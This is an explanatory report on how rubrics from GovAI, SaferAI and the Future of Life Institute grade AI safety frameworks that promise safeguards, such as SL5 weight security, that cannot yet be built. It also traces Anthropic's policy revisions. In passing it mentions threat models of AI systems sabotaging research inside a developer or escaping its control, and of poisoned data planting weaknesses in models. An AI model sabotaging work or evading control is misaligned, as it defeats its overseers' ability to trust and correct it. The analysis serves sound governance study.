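# Whether technically unreachable safeguard promises should lower an AI safety framework's grade

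## What does it mean for a promised safeguard to be out of reach?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will keep the catastrophic risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. The developer says in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and which protections it would apply to a model that had them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). California, New York and the European Union have since started to require such documents from developers of the most advanced models.

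The contents of safety frameworks have become fairly standard. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes what a framework should contain, starting with the severe risks the developer wants to manage, chiefly weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks. For each risk, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which it will require stronger protection. It then explains how it will test models against the threshold, which safeguards it will apply once a model reaches it, and who in the company checks that all this happens. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or encryption that protects the model itself from theft.

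Thresholds and safeguards together make an if-then commitment: if a model reaches the threshold, the named safeguards will be in place. Anthropic carried out such a commitment on chemical and biological weapons. Its safeguards, called ASL-3, were aimed mainly at weapons misuse and theft of the model. To meet that standard, it built classifiers, smaller programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it activated the whole set of safeguards in May 2025. When its tests left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. An if-then commitment takes effect when a sufficiently capable model exists, not on a fixed date, and the developer has considerable control over when that happens because it decides how fast to train its next model.

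Sometimes a model will be ready before its safeguard is. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to commit to acting in that case, for example by restricting further development and public release until effective safeguards exist. Such a commitment is a stop rule. Every framework that existed when the Forum wrote its brief had some form of stop rule.

Developers write these documents themselves, choose their own thresholds and mostly judge their own compliance, so outsiders have started grading them. RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, argued for outside scrutiny in a report on AI security. It said that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company, so other people need a shared way to tell how much protection a stated measure provides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives percentage scores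 for each criterion. Anthropic scored 10% on whether its risk thresholds came with matching numerical thresholds for containment, because it had offered only a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to containment. Such scoring rewards specific and demanding promises. It is less clear how a grader should treat a demanding promise that nobody can yet keep, though at least one rubric, from the research organisation GovAI, includes feasibility as a separate criterion.

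### RAND's five security levels

Protecting model weights is a useful example because specialists have worked out in some detail what the hardest version would require. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has the computing power to run them can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND interviewed around thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five levels of protection by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

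| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights stay on servers and off personal devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
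| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network completely isolated from the outside world |

SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a company that wanted to meet SL5 in full would probably need help from the national security community.

That judgement is narrow, because RAND excluded from the SL5 list any measure that would need novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. The obstacles in 2024 were development work, such as specialised hardware through which an isolated model could still serve customers, and building and reorganisation that might take years. The experts also disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a top priority.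 A grader who calls SL5 reachable or unreachable is taking a side in that dispute, even if the rubric has no criterion for reachability.

### Four obstacles

In this report, a safeguard is unreachable if the developer could not have it working by the time its framework requires it, even if the developer made a serious attempt while keeping its current pace of development. Several different situations fit this definition, and SL5 provides an example of each.

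A safeguard is most obviously out of reach when nobody knows how to build it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of what SL5 would require, on behalf of a non-profit task force that brings together engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. One requirement is to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, since poisoned training data could plant a weakness in the model. They describe reliable detection of such material as an open research problem that requires breakthroughs. RAND claimed to have avoided open research problems, but it considered only the theft of weights and set data poisoning aside, while the task force also wants to prevent sabotage. Whether SL5 is beyond present knowledge therefore depends on which version a developer has promised.

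A safeguard can be buildable and still come too late. Secure facilities take years to construct. Security features in AI chips also take years, and a company that wants them has to approach the manufacturer while the chip is still being designed. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely on a separate processor for part of their memory protection and whose commercial security model excludes physical attack. The task force hopes to make SL5 an available option by 2028 or 2029, mainly for a company close to automating AI research. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both estimates are right, a framework that required SL5 at that threshold would do so a year or more before anyone could supply it.

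Some safeguards are beyond what one company can achieve alone. Staff vetting is the clearest example. Governments can investigate a person's background in ways that a private employer cannot, and the task force describes the five-tier vetting scheme in the draft standard as only the best private approximation of a government clearance. Doing better might take classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legislation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was also the first author of RAND's report, therefore proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Safeguards can also depend on what competitors do. Anthropic has argued that the strongest safeguards in its earlier framework might prove impossible without collective action, and gave this as one reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

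The remaining obstacle is that SL5 would slow the developer's work. RAND warned that SL4 already requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault. The draft standard would have companies carry large transfers between secure sites on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may rule out training one model across several sites. A company could accept these burdens and develop its models more slowly. These burdens therefore put SL5 out of reach only at the present pace, which companies choose under pressure from competitors.

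One safeguard can face all of these obstacles at once, but they require different remedies. For example, funding helps with a long construction schedule if it comes early enough, but it does not provide a security clearance.

### How close SL5 is in December 2026

Nobody has it. On the public evidence the leading companies are well short of SL4 as well.

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She added that none of this was public. The next outside estimate came in December 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta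 (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises the same story as putting both below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair objection to the exact placement.

It matters less for the larger point, because Anthropic had already conceded that point. As Faisal notes, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its current safeguards do not cover nation-state attackers using novel chains of software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that bar. A company has little reason to overstate its own weakness in print. How much of the gap comes from inability is less clear. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies could do much more than they do.

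Anthropic has made more progress in preparing for extreme security than in putting it in place. In May 2026 it wrote in its roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It postponed the first phase of its work on them from May to the end of September so that staff could concentrate on more ordinary hardening. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to learn how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and had looked into the systems that would take longest to change. It planned to run models for use in isolated environments in the near future. It had not focused on physical security to match, according to the update that reported this work. This falls far short of an SL5 facility, but it is enough progress that a grader who had judged isolated networks infeasible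 in the spring would have had to reconsider by the autumn.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has since extended the five-level approach from weights to the know-how behind them, some of which can leak in a brief conversation. A company could one day reach SL5 for its weights and still lose a good part of what it wanted to protect.

### Promises that stopping can keep

If a developer has promised SL5 but cannot build it, the wording of the promise determines whether the developer must break it.

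"We will have safeguard Y by date T" is a promise to deliver, and it fails if nobody can build Y by T, whatever the developer decides. "We will not train or release model X without safeguard Y" is a conditional promise, which the developer can keep either by supplying Y or by not training or releasing X. Leaving X untrained or unreleased requires no invention and no government help, so the developer can keep this promise even if Y is out of reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used this form when it described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until adequate measures were in place. A developer that made such a promise and says it could not comply usually means that it could not comply while continuing to train or release the model.

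An if-then commitment with no stop rule falls between the two forms. Read literally, "if the model reaches the threshold, SL5 will be in place" promises that the developer will have SL5 ready by then. If the commitment also includes a rule to stop until SL5 is ready, the developer can keep it by waiting.

How long the company would have to pause depends on the obstacle. If the safeguard was out of reach only because the company was moving too fast, pausing removes the obstacle. If the safeguard has to be built, the construction schedule gives the pause a rough end date. If it needs an act of government, the company can't control how long the pause lasts, and if it needs a scientific breakthrough, the pause may never end. The company would sacrifice far more in some of these cases than in others, and a sceptic may doubt that it would go through with the pause. That doubt concerns the company's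 resolve, and a grader should not record it as a finding about feasibility.

A stop rule is hardest to apply to weight security, because weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. A developer that trains a dangerous model, tests it and then declines to release it has kept a promise of "no release without SL5", but a hostile state would still want to steal the weights. For this safeguard, the stop rule has to cover training. However, a developer finds out what a model can do largely by testing it, when the weights are already on its servers, and Anthropic reports that even then the tests often fail to settle whether a model has passed a threshold. To keep a promise of "no training without SL5", a company would have to stop early, based on a forecast with some margin for error. This is possible, but if the framework doesn't specify when the company would stop, a reader can't tell whether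 the promise can be kept in practice.

### Commitments, goals and recommendations

This applies only to sentences that bind the developer, and many sentences in safety frameworks do not. In practice, whether a sentence binds the developer depends on what a reader is entitled to expect from it.

A binding commitment entitles the reader to expect the promised safeguard, though a developer with a stop rule may halt instead. Anything else is a breach. Some commitments also have an escape clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards under stated conditions, usually when competitors do not match them. The reader can then hold the developer to its promise only if those conditions have not arisen.

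When a company sets a goal, readers are entitled to a real attempt and an honest report of how it went. Anthropic's roadmap consists of such goals, which the company describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It promises to grade its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to carry it out. When it moved the deadline for its isolated-network project, it published the new date and the reason. Readers may think the reason is poor, but the company did what they were entitled to expect.

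A recommendation is not a promise about the developer's own conduct. When a company writes that the whole industry ought to have SL5 at some threshold, it tells readers what protection it believes would be adequate. It may also owe them a report on the gap between its own measures and its advice to the industry if it has separately committed to provide one, as Anthropic has. Safeguards that appear only as goals or recommendations are aspirational safeguards.

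Some frameworks put these kinds of statement in separate sections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one chapter for its recommendations to the industry, another for the roadmap, and an appendix for commitments related to competitors. Elsewhere, a single sentence can contain two kinds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a line in which Anthropic states that ASL-3 security "is required" and that it expects a higher standard, able to stop theft by state-level attackers, to be required too. Anthropic is bound only by the first part, since the second is a forecast. A grader who read both as promises would give Anthropic credit for security it had never promised, and might later accuse it of breaking a promise.

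## How do existing rubrics score a promise that cannot be met?

Suppose a developer's framework states that SL5 will protect the weights of any model that can automate AI research. The promise is binding, the framework has no stop rule, and the developer will probably have such a model before anyone can supply SL5. Graders' results for this promise would differ across three published schemes, and only one scheme includes a direct test of whether the developer can keep it.

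### The GovAI rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), was meant to give governments, researchers and civil society groups a common way to judge these frameworks. The rubric has three categories. Effectiveness covers whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the developer followed it, adherence covers whether the developer will follow it, and assurance covers whether outsiders can check both. The categories contain seven criteria, each with two to four indicators, for a total of 21 indicators.

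| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy |
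| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review, implementation audits |

A grader gives each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The grade reflects how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the developer's effort matches the stakes. Alaga and colleagues prefer seven separate grades to one overall grade, which they think would lose important detail. The grades could come from a survey of experts, an audit, or a Delphi study, in which experts grade a framework, discuss one another's reasons and revise their grades. They consider audits particularly useful for feasibility and several other criteria, because auditors can see confidential information and interview staff. They did not grade any real framework, so there is no record of how strictly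 they would have applied the criteria.

### How the feasibility criterion works

To grade feasibility, a grader judges whether the promised measures are realistic or too ambitious for the developer, given its present capabilities and constraints.

The difficulty indicator concerns the measure itself. Alaga and colleagues suggest asking whether the necessary science and technology exist yet, whether they will exist by the time the commitment requires them, and whether anyone else has done the same thing. SL5 does badly on all three questions, since no AI developer has achieved it and it may still be missing when a framework calls for it. The timing question is probably the most useful for a grader, because if-then commitments usually concern models that do not exist yet. A safeguard that is missing today should lower the grade only slightly if it will be ready when the model is. But to answer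 the timing question, a grader has to forecast both when the safeguard will be ready and when a model will cross the threshold.

Competence is whether the developer's staff have the knowledge, skills and experience to do what the framework says. Training, hiring, a record of similar work, and partnerships with organisations that have the missing skills all count in the developer's favour. A company that had never run an isolated network could therefore score better on competence by working with people who had.

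Resources include time, money and talent. An unrealistic deadline or an inadequate budget makes a commitment less feasible. If the commitment depends on unusual collaborations or favourable treatment from regulators, as staff vetting for SL5 might, the developer also needs social and political capital.

These indicators cover most of the reasons a safeguard can be out of reach, but they are vague about developers that could succeed by slowing down. A grader could treat a refusal to slow down as a failure to allocate enough time, or could treat the company's pace as a constraint and conclude that the promise is too ambitious. The grade would be low in both cases, and readers could not tell from the letter which judgement the grader had made. An E for feasibility could describe a company that faces an open research problem or one that has not bothered to hire a security team.

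The definitions of the letter grades are also a problem because they assume that results and effort go together. An A requires fully satisfying the criterion with effort clearly in line with the stakes, while an F means failing completely with effort far below them. A developer that works as hard as it can on SL5 but still cannot have it ready in time does not fit any of the six definitions.

### The reason for grading feasibility

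Alaga and colleagues give a practical reason for the criterion. A developer might rely heavily on a promised safeguard to reduce risk and then be unable to implement it. In the SL5 example, the company might train its model expecting the security to be ready, and end up with extremely valuable weights on servers that a determined state could break into. This could happen even if the company made its promise in good faith.

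If reliance is the problem, the penalty should depend on how much the framework relies on the safeguard. An unreachable safeguard is less serious when several other protections overlap with it than when it is the only one. Alaga and colleagues grade the framework as a whole, so a grader can account for this, although they do not explain how.

A stop rule also means that the developer relies on its own willingness to wait until SL5 exists, rather than on SL5 arriving on time. That willingness is closer to what the rubric treats under compliance. It is unclear whether such a company should still get a low grade for feasibility, because Alaga and colleagues describe the difficulty indicator in two ways. In their summary table, it is the difficulty of adhering to the framework, which a company could do by waiting. In the main text, it is the difficulty of implementing the proposed measures, which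 would still be very high for SL5. Two careful graders could therefore give the same framework quite different grades.

### Credibility and feasibility conflict

The credibility criterion measures how likely the framework is to keep risks at an acceptable level, assuming the developer adheres to it. A grader applying it therefore has to imagine SL5 already in place. Since SL5 would protect the weights better than SL3, promising it should raise the credibility grade. It may also raise the robustness grade, because applying stronger measures than the risk strictly requires is one way to earn marks there.

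Alaga and colleagues accept that this could lead to extreme results, and suggest that the ideal framework might nearly rule out training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. Nobody can currently do that. A framework could therefore earn an excellent grade for credibility because of a requirement that no developer knows how to meet.

An untried safeguard can earn only limited credit, because graders also look for empirical evidence and expert agreement that it would work. Both are weak for SL5, since nobody has operated it at an AI company and some of RAND's experts doubted it would stop a determined state. These doubts are about whether SL5 would work once built, however. The credibility grade does not reflect whether SL5 will arrive in time, because the grader has already assumed that it will.

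If the developer replaced SL5 with SL3 in its framework, the grades would move the other way, because the promise would be much easier to keep but the protection would be less adequate. Alaga and colleagues include invented grades for five imaginary frameworks, and some of these have the same pattern. Two have a D for credibility and an F for feasibility, while another has an F for credibility and a D for feasibility. None of the five has better than a D for feasibility.

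The rubric doesn't settle which of these frameworks is better because it has no weights. Alaga and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. They say that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not be praiseworthy even if it had an A for everything else. They do not give a verdict on the opposite case, a framework that would be very safe if followed but that the developer cannot follow. They also expect some readers to average the grades in their heads, and in such an average the gain in credibility could cancel the loss in feasibility.

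A footnote in "A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests one possible formula for an overall grade, which multiplies the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight. Multiplication would prevent a developer from making up for very poor adherence with an impressive set of promises. But feasibility is only one of three criteria under adherence, so good grades for compliance and empowerment could still offset a low grade for a promise the developer cannot keep. The weights would also have no effect on the ranking of frameworks, because they multiply every framework's score by the same amount. A grader who wanted one category to count for more would have to raise its score to a power instead.

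### Sixty-five criteria without a feasibility test

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, uses a different scheme. In December 2025 they assessed twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each developer and criterion, they published a score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

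A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 10% on one it barely acknowledges. Partial treatment scores 25%, moderate treatment 50%, and good treatment with substantial detail 75%. Excellent treatment scores 90%, and 100% is for the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because the researchers wanted to separate a complete absence from a bare mention. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

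Some of this scale's descriptions refer to implementation. A 90% score, for example, means that implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature". This could mislead readers, because the researchers looked only at the text of the frameworks. They scored whether a framework contains a commitment, and they state that they did not assess the commitment's quality. They point out that a company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

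They also acknowledge that, because they took each framework at face value, they may have overrated developers with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. Their example is xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's testing. They add that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

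An unreachable promise of SL5 should do well under this scheme because it is specific and firm, and ties a level of security to a level of capability. For a closely related criterion, the researchers checked whether each framework described the security that a model would need at each capability threshold. G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. Its framework includes the aim that even a state-sponsored group should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, which sounds like at least SL4. OpenAI scored 10% because it did not state what level of security would be enough. G42's score does not take into account whether the company could achieve the security it described. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

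Because of the emphasis on firm wording, a developer that flatly promised SL5 would probably outscore one that wrote, more accurately, that it would try to reach SL5 but might not manage it in time.

Other criteria reduce the advantage. For security measures, 60% of the marks are for defining the measures precisely and 40% are for proving that they meet the required standard. Amazon scored highest on both, with 90% for definition and 50% for proof. A company that has not built SL5 cannot test it, so it would probably lose most of the marks for proof. A company that could build SL5 next year but had not yet tested it would lose the same marks, because it would also lack evidence that SL5 works.

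The effect on the total is also small. Multiplying the weights through each level of the scheme shows that the criterion on which G42 did so well makes up less than 1% of the overall score. The precise definition of security measures makes up about 2.6%, and proof that they suffice makes up about 1.8%. A policy of pausing development when a required safeguard is missing makes up about 3.3%, and no developer scored more than 50% on it in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A developer that added such a policy to its SL5 promise would earn separate marks for the policy and the promise, and the paper did not use the policy to decide whether the developer could keep the promise.

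For one type of safeguard, the rubric also scores plans. Protections against an AI system that escapes its developer's control are still an open research problem, so one criterion covers whether the developer has credible plans to develop them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon shared the highest score, 25%. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had said they intended to develop such protections but had not explained how. Weight security has no equivalent criterion, so a careful plan for reaching SL5 would earn little beyond what the promise itself earned.

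The researchers consider feasibility when they discuss their results, but not when they score companies. They call the 65 criteria an aspirational benchmark, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and suggest two explanations for the low scores. Companies may have chosen not to adopt good governance practices that already exist in other industries, and good methods for measuring and limiting AI risk may not exist yet. These explanations roughly correspond to unwillingness and inability, but a developer lost the same marks either way.

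The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best existing text for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and concluded that higher scores appear feasible within current constraints. Any company can copy another's text, so higher scores are feasible on paper, but this is weaker evidence that companies can deliver the safeguards. A published promise shows only that a company was willing to make it, and the researchers note that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

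### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on personal judgement. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance graded nine companies in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

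In the frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's four areas and some of its evidence, but left the scoring to reviewers, who worked from a short scale. An A means a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds, mitigations and governance, and strong accountability. A C means a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail about governance, and an F means no credible framework. The scale has no instruction to consider whether the developer can do what its framework promises, unless a reviewer reads that into the word "credible". Anthropic received the highest grade in this domain, a B−, followed by OpenAI with a C+ and Google DeepMind with a C.

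Reviewers mostly grade written promises and delivered safeguards in separate domains. The safety frameworks domain covers published policies, the risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, and the current harms domain covers observed results, including how well a model's safeguards withstand attack. A company that promised strong filters against misuse but delivered weak ones could earn a good grade for its framework and a poor grade for current harms, and both would count towards its overall grade.

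The separation is not complete. One of the four indicators for frameworks is risk treatment, which the Future of Life Institute defines as the extent to which the company "has implemented" comprehensive strategies for reducing risk. A reviewer could reasonably mark down a safeguard that was promised but not implemented. Reviewers also looked beyond the documents in at least one respect, giving slightly higher grades to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, partly because these companies have dedicated safety teams.

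Reviewers would find a broken promise hardest to notice in weight security. The institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. Reviewers would therefore see a promise of SL5 when grading the frameworks domain, but a failure to deliver it might not affect any grade. Google DeepMind's framework offers a partial test of how reviewers respond to ambitious security levels. It recommends particular RAND levels for particular capability thresholds, up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. The institute's summary of the reviewers' comments credits the company for this mapping and does not discuss whether the company could reach SL4.

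A company that backed its promise with a plan might get further credit under existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for AI systems at or beyond human ability. The institute expects companies to have detailed roadmaps for defending themselves against well-resourced states before anyone develops critically dangerous systems. The best grade in that domain was a D+, so reviewers considered the plans they saw weak.

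Reviewers set the weights at their own discretion, so they can also penalise a promise they do not believe. Some criticised leading companies for weakening earlier commitments to pause, which suggests that they care whether promises last. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much such doubts lowered a company's grade, or whether two reviewers treated the same promise alike.

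### The same promise under each scheme

The table shows how each scheme scores the SL5 promise from the start of this discussion, first alone and then with an added rule that the developer will not train the model until SL5 is ready.

| Scheme | Credit for promising SL5 | Loss because SL5 is out of reach | Effect of adding the stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues | Higher grade for credibility, perhaps also for robustness | Lower grade for feasibility | Unclear, because "difficulty" has two descriptions |
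| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Marks for a firm and specific commitment | None directly, though few marks for proof | Extra marks under a separate criterion |
| Future of Life Institute | Probably some, for a clear threshold and safeguard | Only if a reviewer chooses to deduct marks | Probably favourable, at the reviewer's discretion |

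## What have developers done when safeguards proved out of reach?

Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its safety framework, so readers can follow how it dealt with safeguards it might not be able to deliver. The company narrowed one requirement in the same month it first applied that requirement, and later turned more demanding requirements into recommendations. In August 2026, an OpenAI model in development appeared to reach the company's highest level of danger, for which OpenAI had not specified any safeguards.

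### The levels Anthropic left undefined

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the right safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. In a February 2026 post, Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards, such as making a model robust against misuse by states, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for it to achieve alone. It had hoped that by the time such safeguards were needed, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help.

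Anthropic wrote that account to justify a change of policy, so it is weak evidence of what readers in 2023 were entitled to expect. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, describes the 2023 rule as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. An escape clause in a footnote at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the clause was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

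Nobody can show that an undefined safeguard is out of reach. A grader in 2023 could have complained that ASL-4 was vague, but had no list of measures to compare with what was technically possible. For the higher levels, all the protection came from Anthropic's promise to wait for safeguards it had not yet described.

Anthropic found that it could not keep an early promise about testing. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous capability. In its review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not yet give confident predictions of that kind. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, called for informal estimates instead. Anthropic described the precise buffer as "still an aspirational goal".

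In the same review, Anthropic also disclosed missing a deadline it could have met. It finished one round of tests three days late because its staff used the extra time to improve them. In both cases the company reported the shortfall, judged the added risk to be minimal and relaxed the rule. In the second case, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A grader reading only the revised text could not tell which rule Anthropic had been unable to follow and which it had chosen not to.

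In March 2025, Anthropic also withdrew a commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. As a result, it no longer had a deadline for defining those tests.

### The insider exclusion of May 2025

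ASL-3 was the first demanding set of safeguards that Anthropic had to put into effect. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3, which included requiring several people to authorise access to model weights and planting fake weights to detect intruders. On 14 May 2025, it amended a footnote that listed the attackers its security did not have to stop. It activated ASL-3 later that month.

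The footnote previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which roughly means very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee acting alone or an ordinary employee whom a state had bribed or coerced.

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argues that the threats did not warrant this protection. It does not list difficulty among its reasons. The danger from chemical and biological weapons arises when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's restrictions, than through theft. It also thought too few employees were capable of theft to affect the risk much. At the relevant threshold for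 AI research, the main danger was that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

The argument about sabotage is sound within its limits. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a thief who published the weights would also give many people a model without safeguards. Theft could still be a serious risk even if a jailbreak is more likely.

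It is hard to tell whether difficulty also played a part. SL3 includes protection against malicious insiders, and Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were only starting on it that month. The original standard would plausibly have been hard to meet in time, but this evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic has since written that implementing ASL-3 "did prove feasible", with a reasonable burden on its operations, but it reached that conclusion about the narrower standard. A grader who checked only whether ASL-3 was active when a model required it would have recorded a success and missed the change in what ASL-3 covered.

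### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic was close to a threshold that would have brought new obligations under its policy. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the policy required an affirmative case, a written argument that the company had identified and mitigated the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but added that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, a comprehensive rewrite that removed both the threshold and the requirement for an affirmative case.

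The rewrite also dropped the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which had implied a pause. It turned security at around SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund equate that level with the old ASL-4 security standard, which was never clearly defined.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued in version 3.0 that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while the others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

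Anthropic also described problems with the old policy in practice. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide clear evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests were too ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Meanwhile, government action had been slow, and the higher safeguards looked very hard for one company to achieve. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

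Another reason, which Williams and Freund attribute to Anthropic, is that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic's evidence that the safeguards were infeasible does not match the change it made. To illustrate the difficulty, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible, but the level it moved into the recommendations was SL4. RAND's warning about SL4 concerned lost productivity, which is a different objection. SL4 may still have been out of reach for Anthropic at its current pace, but a quotation about SL5 does not establish that.

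Even if a safeguard was impossible to build, Anthropic could have kept the promise in its old policy by stopping. Its case for the rewrite therefore depends on the claim that stopping on its own would do more harm than good. Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real and largely accept this justification, but they say they already doubted Anthropic would pause in practice. If they are right, the rewrite changed the company's stated policy more than its likely behaviour. The collective action problem may be a good reason for a company not to stop, but it is not evidence about whether the company could build SL4.

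Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company could not back out of its commitments, an impression that later led some to accuse it of breaking its word.

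### What stayed binding

Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguards. It still commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections or replacing them with others at least as strong. It must also maintain its roadmap and publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models and explaining why it is going ahead. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models would pose anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

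Some of the old promise to wait survives, in commitments that depend on competitors:

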